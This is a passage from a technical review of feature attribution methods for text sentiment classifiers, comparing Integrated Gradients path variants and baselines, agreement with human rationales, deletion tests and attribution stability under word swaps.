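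Further processing can also remove the sign. Aghababaei and colleagues set every score that contradicted the overall prediction to zero before showing the results to psychologists. They also added up scores within grammatical groups, because "not" tended to get most of the score in phrases such as "not lazy". These changes made the highlights easier to understand but hid the words that the method had scored as evidence against the prediction. The psychologists therefore rated the edited highlights rather than the raw attributions.

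### Paths made of real words

The point halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token is normally not the embedding of any token in the vocabulary. Sanyal and Ren worry that the network's gradients at such points are weak evidence of how it handles actual text.

Their alternative, Discretized Integrated Gradients, takes a path that stays closer to real words. For each word, it builds a path of m points backwards from the word to the baseline:

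1. Find the word's nearest neighbours in the embedding table.
2. Pick one as an anchor. The "greedy" version picks the neighbour that needs the least adjustment in the next step.
3. Adjust the anchor so that each of its numbers lies between the word's number and the baseline's. Numbers that already do so stay as they are. The others become the word's number, moved 1/m of the way towards the baseline.
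4. Save the adjusted vector as a point on the path, then repeat from the unadjusted anchor.

The method then multiplies the gradient at each point by the distance to the next point and adds up the results. Suppose a word's embedding is (1.0, 0.8), the baseline is (0, 0), the anchor is (0.7, 0.9) and m is 10. The anchor's 0.7 can stay, but its 0.9 is outside the range from 0 to 0.8, so it becomes 0.72. The saved point, (0.7, 0.72), is still not the embedding of any word, but it may be closer to one than a point on the straight line is. On DistilBERT and SST-2, the average distance to the nearest real embedding was 0.229 with this method, compared with 0.344 on the straight line.

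Adding points makes the approximation worse because it lengthens the path instead of placing the points closer together. The completeness gap rose from 2.3 per cent with 10 points to 11.0 per cent with 300. Sanyal and Ren reduce this gap by inserting midpoints between the existing points.

They report that their method beats Integrated Gradients in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But the careful choice of neighbours may contribute little. When they picked anchors at random from the entire vocabulary, log-odds on IMDb with DistilBERT improved from −0.446 to −0.834, close to their best version's −0.878. They also found only a weak average correlation (0.32) between log-odds and distance to real words, and each of the nine correlations in that average used just three data points.

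### One word at a time

Enguehard raises a different objection to the usual path. When every word changes at once, the intermediate sentence may mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients therefore changes a single word and leaves the rest of the sentence intact:

1. Replace one word with the mask token.
2. Run Integrated Gradients from this masked sentence to the original, so that only that word's embedding changes, and add up the scores of its embedding numbers.
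3. Repeat for every word, then divide all the scores by the same number to normalise them.

Because step 2 adds up the scores, each word's total before normalisation is exactly the output for the full text minus the output with that word masked. This follows from completeness, which Enguehard proves for each word separately. Occlusion computes the same difference when it replaces the word with the mask token. The intermediate points don't affect the exact total, and running the classifier once more for each word would give the same ranking without gradients.

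In the earlier "not good" example, the method would score "good" −1 and "not" −2, as occlusion does, for a total of −3, although the output fell by only 1. With BERT on SST-2, the total of the scores also differed from F(x) − F(x′) by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for ordinary Integrated Gradients.

Enguehard takes the method's good deletion scores as evidence that intermediate sentences should stay close in meaning to the original. A simpler explanation is that the method shares occlusion's built-in advantage in deletion tests. The comparison didn't include occlusion.

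### Does the path matter more than the baseline?

Enguehard ran all three methods with both baselines, deleting or keeping the top 20 per cent of words. Each cell gives comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

| Method and baseline | SST-2, DistilBERT | SST-2, RoBERTa | SST-2, BERT | IMDb, DistilBERT | IMDb, RoBERTa | IMDb, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, padding | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.23 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.12 / 0.29 |
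| Discretized, padding | 0.31 / 0.24 | 0.25 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.15 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.19 / 0.23 |
| Sequential, padding | 0.47 / 0.11 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 0.33 | 0.59 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask | 0.45 / 0.15 | 0.41 / 0.23 | 0.35 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.04 | 0.44 / 0.03 | 0.30 / 0.22 |
| Discretized, mask | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
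| Sequential, mask | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.12 |

The discretized path beats the straight line in every column when the baseline is padding, but with the mask token as the baseline, it has lower comprehensiveness in every column and worse sufficiency in all but one. Its advantage therefore depended on the baseline, and switching ordinary Integrated Gradients from padding to the mask token brought a larger improvement than the discretized path did.

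The sequential method does better. With padding as the baseline, it raises comprehensiveness by 0.12 to 0.40 over the straight-line path, but with the mask token its advantage is never more than about 0.06, and on IMDb with RoBERTa it does worse. In all six columns, changing the baseline of ordinary Integrated Gradients affects comprehensiveness more than this difference.

Even repeating an experiment can change which path scores better. For RoBERTa on IMDb with padding, Sanyal and Ren found that ordinary Integrated Gradients scored higher than the greedy discretized version, 0.226 to 0.198. Enguehard found the opposite, with 0.169 for the ordinary version and 0.187 for the greedy one. Both studies used random samples of 2,000 reviews, so sampling could account for some of the difference.

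Aghababaei and colleagues tested the sequential method with a zero baseline on their agency model. It improved comprehensiveness only for texts of up to about 10 tokens and took 4.7 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

### Newer paths

*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* spaces its intermediate words more evenly. In the paper's own tests on SST-2 and IMDb, it beats both ordinary and discretized Integrated Gradients, except for a tie with the discretized method in comprehensiveness for BERT on SST-2. But the new method starts from the mask token, while the discretized method starts from padding. The ordinary method's SST-2 scores are identical to those Sanyal and Ren got with padding, which suggests that it started from padding too. Enguehard's run of ordinary Integrated Gradients from the mask token has higher comprehensiveness on SST-2 than the new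 method, at 0.445 against 0.389 for DistilBERT and 0.345 against 0.293 for BERT. The improvement may therefore come entirely from the change of baseline, not the new path. Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the choices behind an attribution, including the baseline and the path, which would make it easier to spot when both have changed at once.

Other recent work uses the model to shape the path. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, measure distance by how the model's output responds to changes in the input, then follow the shortest path under that measure. They prove that only such paths satisfy a stricter form of completeness, which rules out cancellation within a feature's score. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several other paths, including one that changes features with small gradients first and one that gradually removes blur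 from an image.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly on large language models because much of the straight path is out of distribution. However, the comparison uses a zero baseline, 20 steps and L2 pooling, so it doesn't show that the path is the cause.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested their path on sentiment in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They split the difference between input and baseline into components and add the largest first. In photographs, this tends to add outlines before texture. A parameter controls how strictly the path follows this order, and at one extreme the path is the straight line.

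Kim and colleagues scored each attribution by its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. With the strictest ordering they tested, the new path scored lower than Integrated Gradients in three of four cases, for example 0.159 against 0.228 for BERT-base on IMDb. It scored higher for BERT-large on IMDb, with 0.175 against 0.162, but gradient times input scored 0.195. The setting nearest to the straight line came within about 0.005 of Integrated Gradients in all four cases. Kim and colleagues conclude that their method is mainly for images, because the largest components of a text's embeddings don't generally correspond to its broad meaning.

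## Does agreement with human rationales show that an attribution is faithful?

Deletion tests feed the classifier altered text, so their results depend partly on the alteration. Comparing an attribution with a human rationale avoids this problem because it needs only the original text, the attribution scores and the words a person marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that this comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Still, when a person and an accurate classifier both call a review positive, they may be responding to the same words. Several studies have measured agreement and run deletion tests on the same classifiers, so we can check whether the methods that agree with people also find the words whose deletion changes the prediction.

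### What the annotators marked

The best-known sentiment rationales come from 2,000 film reviews in which Omar Zaidan and Jason Eisner's annotators marked phrases that supported each review's label. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) point out in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* that nobody told these annotators to mark all the evidence. A comparison with these rationales therefore counts it as a mistake when an attribution highlights a supporting phrase that the annotator skipped.

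DeYoung and colleagues therefore hired two fluent English speakers to mark the 200 test reviews again, this time exhaustively. In a sample of 50 exhaustively marked reviews, the marks cover 19 per cent of the words, compared with 9 per cent in the original training reviews.

For 96 of these reviews, the reported Cohen's kappa is 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. However, this figure compares each annotator with a majority vote, not with the other annotator. With only two annotators, a word presumably needs both votes, so the majority consists of the words that both marked. Each annotator will therefore have marked nearly all of it, which fits the reported recall of 0.99. The precision of 0.69 is more informative, because it suggests that about three in ten of the words one annotator marked were not marked by the other.

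Atanasova and colleagues also use about 27,500 tweets from a Kaggle competition, labelled positive, negative or neutral. The marked words make up about half of the average tweet, and it is hard to say which words would be evidence that a tweet is neutral.

The Stanford Sentiment Treebank does not include rationales. Its annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in a sentence's grammatical tree, from single words up to the whole sentence. Carton and colleagues turned these ratings into rationales by selecting every phrase whose rating is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. This marks 35 per cent of the words and should capture all the strongly worded phrases, but it can mishandle negation. If "good" is rated +1 and "not good" −1, the two ratings are equally strong, so the rule marks "good" and leaves out "not".

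How much annotators disagree depends on the task and the instructions. El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, had ten data scientists mark words in 1,973 sentences from film reviews, with more than one person marking each sentence. They marked nothing in 82 sentences because the sentiment depended on outside knowledge, as in "not even the hanson brothers can save it". In 852 of the other 1,891 sentences, or 45 per cent, the annotators had no marked word in common. On average, they marked 3.1 words per sentence between them and agreed on 0.9. An attribution that matched one annotator's words perfectly would often share none with another's.

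### Measuring agreement

Suppose an annotator reads "The acting is superb and the ending made me smile" and marks "superb" and "made me smile", four of the ten words. An attribution ranks "superb" first, "smile" second, "ending" third, "made" fourth and "me" eighth.

**Token F1** measures the overlap between the words the attribution highlights and the words the annotator marked as the rationale. If the attribution highlights its top four words, three of them are among the four the annotator marked. Precision is the share of highlighted words that the annotator marked, and recall is the share of marked words that the attribution highlighted. Both are 0.75 here. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is also 0.75.

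**Overlap F1** compares whole phrases. A highlighted phrase matches a marked one if they share more than half of the words that appear in either phrase. "Superb" matches exactly. "Ending made" and "made me smile" share one of four words, and "smile" and "made me smile" share one of three, so neither pair matches. One of the three highlighted phrases and one of the two marked phrases have a match, which gives an F1 of 0.40.

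**Average precision** uses the whole ranking, so it doesn't require choosing how many words to highlight. It is the mean of the precision at each marked word's rank. The marked words are at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8, where precision is 1, 1, ¾ and ½, so the average precision is 0.81.

**The area under the precision-recall curve** summarises the same information. The curve plots precision against recall as more words are highlighted, and the area under it is usually close to the average precision.

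Ranking the words of a long text at random gives an average precision close to the share of words the annotator marked. For a short text it is somewhat higher, and for this sentence it would be 0.53. An average precision of 0.57 could therefore be excellent on film reviews and no better than chance on tweets.

Token F1 also depends on how many words the tester chooses to highlight, even when the ranking stays the same.

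| Words highlighted | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 (all) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

Highlighting the whole sentence scores 0.57 without using any information about the classifier or the text. Researchers usually fix the number of highlighted words at the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. This is fair to the methods being compared, but it gives a sentence with one telling word as many highlights as a sentence with six.

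### How well does Integrated Gradients agree with people?

Mihaila (2026), *Learning to Explain*, suggests that Integrated Gradients agrees with human rationales only slightly more than chance. Mihaila tested twelve existing methods on BERT-base with 436 sentences from SST-2, highlighting each method's top three words in each sentence. The paper also proposes ExpNet, a small network that takes BERT's attention weights as input and learns from human rationales which words to highlight. To test ExpNet on sentiment, Mihaila trained it on rationales for two other tasks, detecting hate speech and judging grammar.

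| Method | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| ExpNet | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

(The paper prints the precision and recall for random words in the wrong columns. The values here are the ones that fit the F1 formula.)

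The 95 per cent confidence interval for Integrated Gradients, about 0.26 to 0.32, includes the score for random words. Plain attention weights did better with far less computation.

ExpNet's lead depends on how many words it highlights. Mihaila limited the existing methods to three words per sentence, but ExpNet highlights every word it scores above 0.5. It highlighted 2.3 times as many words as the annotators marked (its recall divided by its precision), while Integrated Gradients highlighted about three-quarters as many. Judging by the precision of randomly chosen words, the annotators marked roughly 26 per cent of the text. If so, highlighting every word would give a precision of 0.26, a recall of 1 and a token F1 of about 0.41, which is slightly higher than ExpNet's F1 and much higher than that of Integrated Gradients.

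In the grammar task, the fixed number was too large. Mihaila highlighted 15 words per sentence, which was nearly always the whole sentence. Five methods had a recall of exactly 1 and a precision of about 0.21, and all twelve existing methods had a token F1 between 0.32 and 0.36. The methods may have ranked the words very differently, but the test could not detect this.

It is also unclear whose judgement the SST-2 figures represent. The main text says that two people annotated the test sentences independently and that their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.84. The appendix says that two people checked highlights produced by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People who start from the same suggested highlights will probably agree more than people who start from an unmarked sentence.

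Mihaila measured only agreement and found that attention agreed better with people than Integrated Gradients did. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran deletion tests on the same type of model, BERT-base, with SST sentences. In these tests, Integrated Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness and nearly matched it on sufficiency. This is only a hint that agreement and faithfulness diverge, because the two studies trained separate models and used different sentences. Studies that measured both on a single model give better evidence, although they tested attribution methods other than Integrated Gradients.

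### Do the methods that agree with people do better on deletion?

DeYoung and colleagues tested three methods on the film reviews, using a classifier that combined BERT with an LSTM. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the third.

| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
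| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees most with human rationales, followed by the gradient and then LIME. The order is reversed for comprehensiveness, so choosing the method with the highest agreement would mean choosing the one with the lowest comprehensiveness. LIME agrees with human rationales barely more than random scores do, yet deleting its top words lowers the prediction three times as much as deleting random words.

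In the table, the order of the methods on one measure does not help predict their order on the other. The table doesn't show that LIME is the most faithful. Deletion tests probably suit LIME, which also works by altering the text, and its lead over attention on sufficiency is tiny. Attention also clearly beats random scores on all three measures.

The pattern extends beyond film reviews. ERASER covers seven datasets, and the method with the best agreement also had the best comprehensiveness on only two of them. The most extreme case was reports of clinical trials, where attention's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.506, compared with 0.014 for random scores. Yet deleting the words that attention ranked highest changed the prediction no more than deleting random words. That classifier was poor, with an F1 of 0.43, so attention may have picked out the relevant passage while the rest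 of the network made little use of it.

#### Three architectures and two kinds of sentiment text

In a broader comparison, Atanasova and colleagues trained five copies each of a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on film reviews, tweets and a task about pairs of sentences. They measured agreement by average precision. To measure faithfulness, they masked from 0 to 100 per cent of the tokens in steps of 10, in order of their scores, and calculated the area under the model's F1 curve. A lower area is better because it means F1 fell sooner.

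The table gives the results for BERT. "Mean" and "L2" refer to the two ways of pooling the scores of a word's embedding numbers.

| Method | Film reviews, agreement | Film reviews, masking | Tweets, agreement | Tweets, masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.079 | 49.3 | 0.573 | 56.5 |
| LIME | 0.127 | 59.0 | 0.745 | 42.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.168 | 65.8 | 0.716 | 53.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.091 | 69.0 | 0.710 | 52.2 |
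| Gradient, mean | 0.187 | 49.3 | 0.725 | 39.2 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.118 | 64.5 | 0.620 | 55.5 |
| Gradient times input, L2 | 0.193 | 50.2 | 0.774 | 37.0 |

On film reviews, every method agrees with human rationales more than random scores do, and the best agrees more than twice as much. But no method beats random scores in the masking test, and four do much worse. For example, sampled Shapley values have twice the average precision of random scores, yet BERT kept more of its performance when the researchers masked the words those values ranked highest than when they masked random words.

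This result is so bad that the attributions may not be the only cause. Guo and colleagues found occlusion among the best existing methods in their IMDb deletion test, and LIME did well on ERASER's version of the same reviews. All four methods that did much worse than random produce signed scores, which should help them here. A mix-up over which class the scores refer to would hurt those methods but not the unsigned ones. The results also varied widely between the five copies of the model, with a standard deviation of about 14 points for LIME.

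On tweets, agreement with human rationales and faithfulness mostly rank the methods similarly. Of the six methods, gradient times input with L2 pooling scores best on both measures, and its mean-pooled version scores worst. Judging by this model and dataset alone, agreement might seem a fair guide to faithfulness.

The CNN's results on the same tweets don't support that conclusion. Sampled Shapley values had an average precision of 0.789 against the human rationales and a masking score of 64.7. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that passes only non-negative values back through the network, had an average precision of 0.501 with mean pooling, below the 0.573 for random scores. Yet its masking score was 44.9, nearly 20 points better than that of the Shapley values, so it was better at finding words that the CNN needed.

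Atanasova and colleagues conclude that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties and warn against using agreement to estimate faithfulness. They still report agreement because they assume users will find an explanation easier to understand if it resembles their own reasoning.

Random scores have an average precision of 0.079 in this study and 0.259 in ERASER, although both used reviews from the same collection. This is probably because Atanasova and colleagues used the original rationales, while DeYoung and colleagues used the exhaustive ones. The raw agreement figures of the two studies are therefore not comparable.

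#### Short rules that people like

El Zini and colleagues found a similar split with eight sentiment classifiers. They compared LIME and SHAP with anchors, a method that looks for a small set of words that nearly guarantees the prediction whatever the other words are. Anchors agreed best with the human rationales, but most classifiers performed worst when given only the words that anchors had picked. BERT's accuracy was 93 per cent with LIME's words, 88 per cent with SHAP's and 67 per cent with those from anchors.

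This test is not quite fair to anchors. The method checks its rules by replacing the other words with random words of the same grammatical type, so the chosen words are meant to be enough within a sentence, not on their own. The test also measures accuracy against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. El Zini and colleagues treat LIME's high accuracy as a sign that it captures the sentiment of the sentence, which is different from capturing how the classifier reached its prediction.

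### Agreement without looking at the model

These comparisons all rely on deletion or masking, so faults in those tests could explain the mismatch. Mihaila takes this view, listing problems with faithfulness measures, including out-of-distribution inputs and redundancy, and calling agreement with human rationales a "more principled" way to evaluate explanations where human understanding matters most. These problems are real, but they don't make agreement a measure of faithfulness. It is also possible to argue against relying on agreement without using deletion tests.

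A program that highlights every word on a list of sentiment words, without ever running the classifier, can agree with human rationales more than a perfectly faithful attribution method does. Both agree with the annotators on reviews where the classifier relies on sentiment words, so agreement cannot distinguish them there. If the classifier relies on something else, such as an actor's name, the faithful method loses points for highlighting the name, while the program still gains points for highlighting "superb". The program therefore scores higher on the reviews where a developer most needs to know what the classifier is doing.

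Mihaila's own procedure nearly carries out this thought experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced the SST-2 training rationales, had no access to the BERT classifier. On a small set of sentences marked by people, its highlights had a token F1 of 0.66 to 0.69, almost twice that of the best existing attribution method on the test set. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the sentences were different and Mihaila had picked the best of seven prompts. But if agreement measured faithfulness, Claude's highlights would be the best available explanation of BERT, even though Claude never saw the classifier.

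ExpNet uses BERT's attention weights, but it is trained only to match human rationales. In one example, LIME and Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "ride" and "for", which Mihaila says "may be salient to the model" but were not what people identified. If those words did influence BERT's prediction, a faithful attribution should highlight them, as LIME and Integrated Gradients did and ExpNet did not.

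Attributions from an untrained network can also agree with human rationales better than random scores do. Atanasova and colleagues computed attributions for untrained copies of their models, with random weights. On film reviews, the gradients of the untrained LSTM had an average precision of 0.106 with L2 pooling, against 0.108 for the trained LSTM and 0.079 for random scores. Perhaps the untrained network reacts more to words in certain positions, and reviewers tend to put their verdicts there. The trained LSTM was a weak classifier, with an F1 of 0.57, and for BERT the untrained copies did no better than random. Still, an agreement score above the random level doesn't prove that an attribution reflects anything the model has learned.

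Agreement can also be low when we know which words the model used. One of the models in ERASER has two parts. The first selects words from the review, and the second predicts the sentiment from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues therefore regard the selection as faithful by construction. A version trained without human rationales predicted the sentiment of the film reviews with an F1 of 0.92, but its selected words had a token F1 of 0.32 with the human rationales and an overlap F1 of 0.01. If annotators marked 19 per cent of the words, as in the exhaustively marked sample, highlighting the entire review would also get a token F1 of 0.32.

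A selection of this kind shows only which words the second part received, not how much each one affected the prediction, and some could be filler. Even so, judging the selection by its agreement with people would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether the prediction was based on it.

### How do classifiers respond to the human rationales themselves?

If classifiers relied on the same words as people, human rationales should do well in deletion tests. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including the film reviews and SST, with four types of classifier. They deleted the words people had marked, or kept only those words, and measured the change in the predicted probability.

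For RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, deleting the human rationale lowered the predicted probability by an average of 0.3 to 0.5, depending on the dataset. The film reviews had the second-largest drop of the six datasets, even though people had marked only 11 per cent of the text, by Carton and colleagues' count. Accurate sentiment classifiers evidently depend on many of the words that people mark. But much of the predicted probability remained, so the unmarked words could often support a good part of RoBERTa's prediction.

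Keeping only the marked words improved RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews, presumably because this removed plot summary and other distractions. On SST, accuracy fell, although Carton and colleagues had built the SST rationales to include every strongly worded phrase. One reason may be that their rule can drop a negation and keep the word it negates, reducing "not good" to "good".

They also deleted random parts of the rationales to see how quickly the effects faded. For both sentiment datasets, the remaining rationale words alone still supported most of the prediction. But when a few rationale words were left in the rest of the text, deleting the others had much less effect. This suggests that sentiment rationales are redundant. A reviewer who dislikes a film usually says so several times, and any one of those remarks is enough to convey the sentiment. An attribution could correctly report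 that the classifier relied on two of ten such remarks and still get a recall of only 0.2.

Human rationales also stay the same when the model changes. Carton and colleagues repeated their measurements during training and found that RoBERTa's accuracy settled after one pass through the data, while the effects of deleting or keeping the rationales continued to fluctuate. Most of the fluctuations were modest, but they mean that two versions of a classifier can be equally accurate and still depend on the marked words to different degrees. An attribution method should give those versions different scores. It would then agree with the rationale more for one version than for the other, even if it were equally faithful to both.

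The results also depend on the type of classifier. On five of the six datasets, the marked words preserved the predictions of logistic regression or random forests, two simpler models, better than those of RoBERTa. But if a model's probabilities all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, removing words can't change them much, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that simple models reason more like people. When Carton and colleagues rescaled the results by the effect of deleting the whole text, the simpler models mostly lost their advantage.

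### People misread the highlights

Token F1 and average precision compare scores with marks directly. In many evaluations, someone just looks at the coloured words and decides whether they make sense. That adds another source of error, because people don't perceive the scores as displayed.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews. The colour of each word represented its supposed importance to a sentiment model, but the importance scores were random. Participants rated one word in each sentence from 1 to 7 for how important they thought it had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total. Because the colours represented importance, a perfect reader would have based the ratings on colour alone.

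The ratings also depended on factors unrelated to the score. People rated short words as less important than their colours implied, possibly because a short word has a smaller coloured area. They gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and words with strong sentiment. Capital letters, the word's position and the number of sentences the participant had already seen also affected the ratings. When the researchers repeated the study with Integrated Gradients scores instead of random ones, word length still had an effect.

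The effect of sentiment matters most when people judge faithfulness by eye. If an attribution gives "superb" and "the" the same score, readers will tend to see "superb" as more important. This makes the highlights look more sensible than they are, and it benefits an attribution with no connection to the model as much as a faithful one. Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, but a clearer display can only help people read the scores, not judge whether they are right.

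### What disagreement can reveal

Human rationales can still help check attributions. A classifier that labels 95 per cent of varied reviews correctly must use information related to sentiment, and words like "superb" and "dull" are the most obvious source. Carton and colleagues' deletion results support this for RoBERTa. If an attribution method rarely highlights sentiment words for such a classifier over thousands of reviews, something probably needs explaining. The near-random agreement of Integrated Gradients with human rationales on SST-2 is an example, especially since LIME agreed better on the same model. Integrated Gradients may have missed words that BERT relied on, or its settings may have been unsuitable.

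This argument works only for large disagreements, averaged over many reviews. Annotators often differ from one another, leave out evidence and mark whole phrases when the classifier may need only one word, so a token F1 of 0.35 rather than 0.33 is no reason to prefer a method. The argument is weaker for individual reviews, because even an accurate classifier may rely on something odd in some of them. It doesn't apply to the classifier's mistakes, where a faithful attribution may well look wrong. Mihaila tested only sentences that BERT had classified correctly, and Atanasova and colleagues computed agreement for the correct label, so neither study shows how well attributions explain the errors that developers most want to understand.

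When an attribution highlights something strange, the next step is to experiment on the classifier. Suppose Integrated Gradients ranks a director's name first in many negative reviews, and no annotator has marked it. A developer could replace the name with other names in those reviews and count how often the prediction changes. If it changes often, the classifier has learned to treat the name as a sign of a negative review, and the attribution has revealed a fault that the human rationales would not have. If it hardly changes, either the attribution is misleading or the other words in the reviews are enough to support the prediction. Token F1 would penalise the highlighted name equally in each case.

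## Do the scores change when the input or the model changes?

A direct way to test whether an attribution follows the model is to change the text or the model and compare the scores before and after. Agreement with human rationales can't show this. A faithful attribution should change if the edit alters the model's reasoning and hardly change if it doesn't. But researchers can't observe the reasoning, so they have to guess from the model's predictions whether it has changed.

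### Small changes to the input

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined a measure of explanation stability called max-sensitivity. It is the largest change in the scores that any small change to the input can cause:

SENS_max(φ, f, x, r) = max ‖φ(f, y) − φ(f, x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here φ(f, x) is the list of scores for model f at input x, and r limits how far y can be from x. A lower value means a more stable attribution. Researchers estimate the maximum by trying many random inputs within distance r of x.

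For example, the earlier function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises until x = 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 1.005 with r = 0.01, the gradient has a max-sensitivity of 1, because it is 0 at 1.005 but 1 at 0.995. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives scores of 1 and 0.995 at these two points, so its max-sensitivity is only 0.005. But the gradient is still correct, because the slope of f does change at x = 1.

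Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may change because the model is sensitive at that point, and that suppressing the change could make the explanation less accurate. They add that constant scores would have a perfect max-sensitivity of zero. But they also show that if an explanation changes much more than the model's output does, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby, so extreme instability does count against an explanation.

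Moderate smoothing can improve both measures. On images of handwritten digits, averaging Integrated Gradients over noisy copies of the input lowered its max-sensitivity from 0.47 to 0.26 and its infidelity from 1.88 to 1.72. Sarpong and Commey conclude that the real conflict is between accuracy at the input and accuracy averaged over nearby inputs.

Max-sensitivity suits images because a photograph can become slightly brighter, but text has no real equivalent to such a small change. A small radius around the embedding of "tedious" may contain no other word, so the measure would describe how the scores respond to vectors that the classifier never receives. A radius large enough to include other words may include some with different meanings. Tests for text therefore usually swap whole words for synonyms, and whoever designs the test has to decide which swaps count as small.

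### Swapping words without changing the prediction

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, searched for swaps that keep the predicted label but change the attribution as much as possible. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Rank the words by how much the prediction changes when each one is left out.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked word, try up to 50 near-synonyms of the same part of speech. Discard any sentence that has a different predicted label or is too far from the original in meaning, as measured by a sentence encoder.
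3. Compute the attribution for each remaining sentence and keep the one whose scores differ most from the original scores.
4. Go on to the next word, stopping when half the words have changed.

They applied this to Integrated Gradients on 500 SST-2 sentences, with padding as the baseline input and 50 steps. The table gives the average rank correlation between the scores before and after the swaps, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. "Search" is the sentence that changed the scores most, and "random" is a random choice among the sentences that kept the label. The third model is BERT trained on adversarial examples to make its predictions harder to flip.

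| Words swapped | DistilBERT, search | DistilBERT, random | RoBERTa, search | RoBERTa, random | Hardened BERT, search | Hardened BERT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

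For a typical SST-2 sentence of 19 words, the first row of the table corresponds to swapping one word. The search lowers DistilBERT's correlation from 1 to 0.65. A random synonym swap lowers it to 0.80, so more than half of the drop doesn't depend on the search. The true averages are somewhat lower than the table shows, because Sinha and colleagues set negative correlations to zero.

They conclude that Integrated Gradients is fragile, but some of the swaps probably altered the model's reasoning. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick". The model still predicted "negative", but the probability of that label fell from 0.98 to 0.57. The swaps also made the text less natural. For DistilBERT, the selected sentences had an average perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model) of about 287, compared with 131 for the originals.

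Falling confidence can't be the whole explanation, though. A few swaps changed the two models' attributions about equally, even though RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 after four swaps and DistilBERT's fell from 0.97 to 0.82. The paper also compares LIME with Integrated Gradients, but that comparison isn't reliable because the paper reports identical figures for two different measures.

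#### Keeping the output steady as well

The stability test by Yin and colleagues is stricter because the model's output score must also stay within a set margin. They tested 200 reviews from each dataset and averaged over three trained copies of each model. The table gives the results for BERT. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | SST-2, stability | SST-2, compr. | Yelp, stability | Yelp, compr. |
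|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.34 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.51 |

Integrated Gradients is the second most stable of these methods on both SST-2 and Yelp. It is far more stable than gradient times input, perhaps because averaging the gradient over many points evens out irregularities at individual points. The most stable method in the study was the researchers' own, a multi-step version of the gradient that scored 0.85 on SST-2 and 0.83 on Yelp.

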